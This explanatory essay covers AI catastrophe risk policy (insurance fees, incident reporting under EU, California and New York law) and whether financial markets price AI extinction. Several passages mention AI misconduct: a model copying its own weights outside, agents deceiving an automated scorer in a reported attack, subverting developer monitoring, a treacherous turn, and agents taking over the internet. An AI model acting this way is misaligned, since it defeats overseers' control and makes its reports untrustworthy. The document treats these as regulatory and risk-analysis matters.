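Trout would have the government insure AI developers against disasters that private insurers won't cover, and charge them a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk. To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would pay more for answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if respondents expect most others to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the danger to reduce their fees, so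 the government could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Some of the fee revenue would go to safety research chosen partly by the developers.

Trout presents this as an alternative to Weil's proposal. He argues that punitive damages for unrealised harm may be unconstitutional, that related small harms may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates would vary widely. He also doubts that developers would get a clear enough signal, and suspects that some would rather spend money on lawyers than on safety.

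The fee's main advantage is that a developer pays it before training, whether or not its system ever causes an accident. It can therefore charge for a danger that comes without warning, which neither Hanson's nor Weil's scheme can do. However, the fee relies even more on opinion, because no accident has yet revealed anything about the system. For a one in a million chance of extinction, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $80 billion, but if the surveyed experts settled on one in 100 million, it would be only $800 million. For existential risk, the fee would in effect be a tax, because, as Trout concedes, no government could pay out after such a catastrophe.

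### What developers have to report

Victims, insurers and other developers can respond to a near miss only if they hear about it. The main laws in Europe, California and New York require reports of serious accidents, but mostly not of near misses.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does a near miss without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the incident | Generally no, though the code may cover some security breaches |
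| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | Only in the same case as in California |

Both American laws also require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White.

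The EU AI Act's own reporting rules cover only actual harm, but its code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside computer. A developer might have to report this even if someone deleted the copy before it did any harm.

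Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says an earlier version of New York's law would have required reports of events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced this much broader requirement with California's four kinds of incident.

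The Hugging Face attack shows how narrow the exception for deception is. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion that both laws use to define a catastrophic risk. The agents did deceive, but mainly to fool an automated scorer. The laws require deception to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", and lawyers could argue about whether this did. Under New York's earlier wording, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack.

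Reports may also take a long time to help anyone else. Both states keep them out of public records, which protects companies' secrets and may encourage companies to be frank. Officials can share the reports with other parts of government and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Another developer with the same fault might therefore wait a year for a summary too general to help it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries might include a near miss if the developer thought it important enough.

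### Costly accidents and honest reports

High damages could discourage the reporting that learning depends on. With the earlier values in Hanson's formula, a near miss that met four conditions would cost its developer $81 million. New York's maximum fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The law applies these fines to developers with revenues above $500 million, so the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that faced a first fine and cared only about money would report the near miss only if it was about 99% sure that someone would find out anyway. It might also avoid looking for such incidents, since it can't report what it hasn't noticed.

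Lawmakers could change this calculation. If prompt reporting halved the damages and the fine for failing to report were $100 million, it would pay to report whenever the chance of discovery was above about 22%. American aviation's leniency towards pilots who report their mistakes works somewhat like this, but the airline still has to compensate the victims of a crash.

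## Whether financial markets would see a catastrophe coming

Investors who expect AI to cause a disaster can trade on that belief before any developer reports a near miss, and prices will move if enough of them do. Some economists therefore treat calm markets as evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Tyler Cowen also looks at what worried people do with their own savings, and suspects that few of them really expect a catastrophe. Both arguments hold only if someone who foresaw the catastrophe could profit from it and survive to spend the money.

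### Cowen's challenge

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something, such as a share index, at an agreed price until a certain date. The owner profits if the market price falls well below the agreed price, and otherwise loses at most what the option cost. Puts are cheap when the agreed price is far below today's price, because they pay out only after a crash.

In August 2026 Cowen argued on Marginal Revolution that people who fear AI should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on cheap puts and keep the rest of their money in shares. He expects great trouble well before everyone dies, so they could collect in time. If the trouble never comes, they will have bought insurance they didn't need. He doesn't accept investments in AI companies as a sign of sincerity, because someone can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on them. He says few worried people, if any,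 buy puts, though he gives no figures. He suggests that deep down they don't expect things to go so badly.

His argument requires harm to grow gradually over time, which a smooth distribution of harm doesn't guarantee. AI has to cause a crisis that people survive, the crisis has to bring down share prices, and the owner of the puts has to have time to spend the money. Many of the people he is addressing expect a two-peaked distribution, so they have no reason to expect that sequence.

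### Why worried people own shares

Tom Chivers, whose boom-or-death view prompted Cowen's post, had been replying to the cruder suggestion that worried people should bet against shares directly. An investor can do this by borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If the shares double in price, the investor loses as much as the sale brought in. Chivers thinks this would be a terrible idea in the boom he considers most likely, and pointless if everyone dies. Buying puts instead would limit the loss in a boom to the price of the puts, but it would still be pointless if everyone dies.

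The commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that the investment advice he hears from people worried about AI is mostly optimistic. They told him to buy Nvidia shares and to get a job at Anthropic that paid partly in shares. Some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises quickly. He argues that, for an ordinary investor, the worried and the optimists make the same prediction, that AI will transform the economy, while people who think AI is a bubble disagree with both. He finds it a little embarrassing that the worried view is so hard to distinguish from optimism. This is also a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from prices, because a rise in AI shares fits both views.

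A simple model of saving supports the same conclusion. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints an analysis in which an investor divides money between bonds, AI shares and other shares. An investor who expects to die soon should spend more now, but has no reason to divide the remaining savings differently. However, the model assumes that the average and variability of share returns never change. This leaves out the crash Cowen has in mind, so the model can't show that he is wrong to expect one.

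Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* is Cowen's reply to further objections from Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Cowen says that if people aren't sure which shares would fall, the risk can't be very systemic. That seems right, since a disaster large enough to worry about should bring down the whole index. He tells people who don't know when the disaster will come that they don't need a ten-year option and can buy some puts as the evidence mounts. That is also reasonable, but each year's puts cost money, and the wait might be long.

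### Whether anyone else would notice in time

Another critic, whom Cowen quotes without naming, argues that there would be no intermediate crisis because AI systems will already control all the infrastructure by the time any human starts to worry about a takeover. Cowen points out that the critic is a human who is already worried. If the problems multiply and become public, for example through cyberattacks, other people and the markets should notice them too. Cowen also asks why the critic holds the view so strongly if the evidence will never persuade anybody else.

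The essayist Rohit Krishnan makes a similar point on Strange Loop Canon. Investors usually make money by being right before other people come to agree with them. Someone who refuses every bet on disaster has to believe both that they are right and that nobody else will realize it until it is too late.

This is a strong reply to people who expect evidence to build up in public, and some did in 2026. It is weaker against people who rely on a theoretical argument, such as the one for a treacherous turn, which implies that the systems will look safe. A person can find that argument convincing and still expect most investors to reject it for years. Cowen calls this position absurd but concedes that it isn't strictly self-contradictory. Krishnan first thought that people who expect a sudden and undetectable end could find a bet, but he changed his mind. He suggests that they could ask a bank to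 design a special contract, but that it would be expensive and might not help. He also fairly calls their belief unfalsifiable, though that doesn't make it false.

Share prices may not fall when investors become worried, although Cowen's reply also assumes they will. Suppose investors come to believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of tripling company profits. They could reasonably pay more for shares than they do today, since they will be alive to own them only if things go well. Share prices could even rise while people lost control, if AI systems ran the companies profitably.

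### What the puts would pay

Suppose a share index stands at 7,600, and an investor can pay 76 for a put option, which is the right to sell the index at 5,320 at any time in the next year. If the index halves to 3,800, the put is worth 1,520, or 20 times what it cost, so $5,000 spent on puts would become $100,000. The table compares this with investing $5,000 in the index.

| What happens during the year | $5,000 of puts becomes | $5,000 of shares becomes | Is there time to spend it? |
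|---|---|---|---|
| A slow crisis, in which AI disasters halve share prices | $100,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| A boom, in which shares rise 30%, and then a sudden takeover | Nothing | $6,500 | Only before the takeover |
| No disaster, and shares rise 7% | Nothing | $5,350 | Yes |

On average, the puts pay for themselves if the chance of a slow crisis is at least 5% a year, whatever the chance of a sudden takeover. Suppose Ann gives a sudden takeover a 4% chance each year and a slow crisis 1%. If she spends $5,000 on puts, she should expect to get back $1,000. Ben gives a takeover 0.1% and a slow crisis 8%, so he should expect to get back $8,000 for the same $5,000. Ben should buy the puts and Ann shouldn't, even though she thinks a takeover is 40 times as likely as he does.

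A person's failure to buy puts is therefore evidence about how likely they think a survivable crash is, but it is only weak evidence about their p(doom). Cowen's challenge is a good one for people who say they expect a series of terrible AI accidents before the end, but it barely applies to people like Ann.

Two adjustments make puts more attractive. First, money would be worth more to Ann in a crash, because her other savings would shrink and she might lose her job. If each dollar were worth twice as much to her then, the puts would be worth buying at a 2.5% chance of a slow crisis. Second, Cowen argues that someone who buys puts out of savings and then dies suddenly hasn't given up anything, because they would never have spent the money. If the chance of dying in a takeover is 4% a year, Ann has about an even chance of dying in one within 17 years, so money she saves to spend then should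 be worth about half as much to her. But if she believes this, she would do better to spend the $5,000 on a holiday now than on puts she expects to lose money on.

The crisis must also be large enough for the puts to pay. In the example, they pay nothing if the index falls by a quarter. Cowen mentions $100 billion in added costs from cyberattacks as a serious but mundane harm that worried people tend to dismiss. American shares are worth tens of trillions of dollars, so a loss of that size would be less than 1% of their value and would probably not, by itself, cause the kind of crash these puts insure against. A much larger cyberattack might cause one, but it might also close the exchanges.

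Ben could start buying puts years before a crisis and still make money. If he buys $5,000 of them every year and the crisis comes in the tenth, he has spent $50,000 and receives $100,000. He would lose money only if he had to wait more than 20 years. But the puts would also pay out if shares crashed because AI disappointed, which is nearly the opposite of what most people worried about AI expect. Whether someone owns puts is therefore weak evidence of whether they fear AI.

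### Real interest rates

Economists have looked for a price that would move even if nobody expected a crash. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose the long-term real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be fabulously rich. If many people thought either was likely, fewer would save and more would want to borrow, so lenders could charge more. In a standard formula,

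real interest rate = d + s × g

where g is the growth rate of the economy and s measures how much people dislike having uneven living standards over time. The discount rate, d, measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and it includes their yearly chance of dying. If d is 1% and s is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and the explosive growth of 30% a year that some people expect from AI gives 31%. If AI instead added a 5% yearly chance of extinction, d would rise to 6% and the real interest rate to 8%.

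Actual rates were far below these figures. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors have made a mistake worth perhaps $1 trillion in the market for American government bonds alone.

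They found a clear link between real rates and later economic growth but almost no direct evidence on extinction, so for that they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills in middle age, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

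Individuals don't set interest rates, though, and critics of the argument question whether anyone would profit from correcting the market. A trader who bets on higher rates profits only if other investors also come to expect the catastrophe before it happens. If most of them would still doubt it a week beforehand, even a trader who knew the date for certain couldn't profit by moving the price today. An approaching asteroid would be different, because astronomers could show everyone where it was going. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few traders saw the danger and made fortunes, but they didn't have enough money to shift the whole market.

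Defenders answer that fast growth or smaller disasters would probably come before a catastrophe, so interest rates would rise and traders who had bet on the rise would profit in time. Those smaller disasters are the intermediate crisis Cowen describes. Low rates therefore count against a forecast of catastrophe that includes such a crisis, but count much less against one that doesn't.

Fear of a survivable disaster lowers interest rates, because people save more when they fear hard times. Suppose investors come to believe that AI adds 1% a year to the chance of extinction, which should raise rates by about one percentage point. If they also come to believe that AI may cause a terrible slump, and this lowers rates by the same amount, rates will not move even though investors are far more worried.

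Rates did rise in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers* reports that in October the yield (the annual return) on ten-year American government bonds reached its highest level in decades before falling to 5.23%. But that yield isn't adjusted for inflation, which a war in the Middle East had worsened by raising oil prices. By 4 December the yield was 5.00%, and consumers expected prices to rise by 3.5% over the following year. Subtracting expected inflation leaves a real rate of 1.5%, close to the ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022. The comparison is rough, since consumers' forecasts for one year may be a poor guide to the next ten, but it doesn't suggest that investors had begun to expect extinction or explosive growth.

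### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on so many things that sudden changes in them may be more informative than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) measured how American bond yields moved around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. Dropping any one, two or three releases didn't remove the pattern.

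They also sorted the releases by how forecasts on the site Metaculus changed afterward. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. This suggests that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but Chow and colleagues' argument would predict that yields rise if good news about AI made a boom or extinction more likely. In a simple model, the average release either made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or lowered by about 0.1 percentage points the yearly chance they gave to extinction or to such abundance that savings no longer matter.

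The second reading is hard to believe if taken literally. Thirty releases that each lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance by 0.098 percentage points would lower it by almost three points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, which amounts to about 60% over 30 years. News between the releases could have raised their estimate, but the calculation suggests that something else explains much of the fall.

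Several explanations are possible. Gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people, who save a large part of them and buy safe bonds. Howard Kung and his colleagues have argued that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Kung discusses the puzzle in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right. Cowen was less cautious about an earlier version of the research, and in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) he answered the title's question with "No".

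The pattern may depend on which models the researchers count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 releases, including 23 open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so it would be odd if investors thought one made extinction less likely and the other more likely. They may care more about who will profit. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forward Metaculus's forecast and those that pushed it back, which weakens the case that news about AI progress was moving bonds. The samples are small, and the rise around open models was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed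 ones.

### AI shares as a hedge

Share prices contain less information about extinction than bond yields do. Suppose one asset that pays out in 2050 costs $40 today and another costs $30. If investors come to think there is a 20% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, the prices should fall to $32 and $24, which leaves the ratio between them at four to three. Andrews and Farboodi prove a general version of this result. Comparing the share prices of Nvidia and a supermarket chain can therefore show what investors expect if people survive, but not how likely they think survival is.

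AI shares can also be expensive because investors are worried about AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who fear that a sudden leap in AI will take away their income. In the main example, the leap raises the economy's output by half but halves the typical investor's share of it, leaving that investor a quarter poorer. AI shares pay off in that situation, so investors buy them partly as insurance. If such a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

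The possibility of extinction shrinks this gap, because it removes some of the futures in which the insurance would pay out. If one leap in five kills everyone, AI shares are 1.7 times as expensive as others, relative to dividends, instead of twice as expensive. But the model also gives a ratio of 1.7 if the leap has a 0.8% chance of happening each year and never kills anyone. So the same prices fit both no risk of extinction and a risk of 0.2% a year, or about 2% over a decade.

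Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper, and warns in a preface that one of its results is wrong as stated. That result is about whether people would want to block AI, and not about share prices. The model shows why a worried person might buy AI shares as insurance, contrary to Cowen's view that only bets against the market are revealing. It doesn't prove that investors buy them for that reason.

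### How prices reacted to the warnings of 2026

News about AI could change investors' expectations in several ways, and no single price separates them.

| If investors came to expect | Long-term real interest rates should | Cheap puts should | AI shares, compared with others, should |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe AI boom | Rise | Get cheaper, if a crash seems less likely | Rise |
| A survivable AI crisis | Probably fall | Get dearer | Rise or fall, depending on who suffers |
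| Sudden extinction | Rise | Change little, since nobody could collect | Change little, unless extinction replaces an expected boom |
| A slowdown in AI development | Fall, if they had been expecting faster growth | Get dearer, if the boom seems fragile | Fall |

If real interest rates rose but AI share prices did not, that would be the closest thing to a sign that investors feared extinction, although government borrowing could cause the same pattern.

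Over the weekend of 12–13 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and warned that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should slow down. Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reports that an index of American chip shares fell 5.1% that Monday. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% in Tokyo.

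The rest of the market was hardly affected. ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down only 0.6% in morning trading, and that more of its shares had risen than fallen. Software companies that had lost value because of competition from AI recovered some of it, with Intuit up 5.6%. According to the German market report *MÄRKTE USA/Schwach*, the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also rose, while the ten-year bond yield rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. If investors had concluded that morning that AI added even 1% a year to the chance of extinction, then by the formula above, rates should have risen by about 100 times as much.

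The market appears to have expected a slowdown in AI spending. Even that is uncertain, because oil prices jumped about 4% the same day and an interest rate decision was due on the Wednesday. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, which gave SoftBank's investors a reason to sell unrelated to the internet being overrun.

Investors reacted about as strongly to ordinary business news. Chip shares fell 3.4% on one day in October after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion lower than it had previously indicated, according to Asianet Newsable. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) describes how a fictional blog post by Citrini Research had driven down software shares in late February. The post imagined AI causing mass unemployment and a financial crisis in 2028. Cowen dismissed its economics, but the episode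 supports his claim that investors will respond to alarming stories about AI. However, in the scenario the post described, people survived and companies lost money.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off* describes a larger fall on 4 December, when investors worried that AI might not earn enough to justify its cost. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public the month before, briefly hit a record high that day but ended it 1.6% lower. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had warned that AI might soon be able to take over the internet. Investors who believed him could have seen that as a reason to buy.
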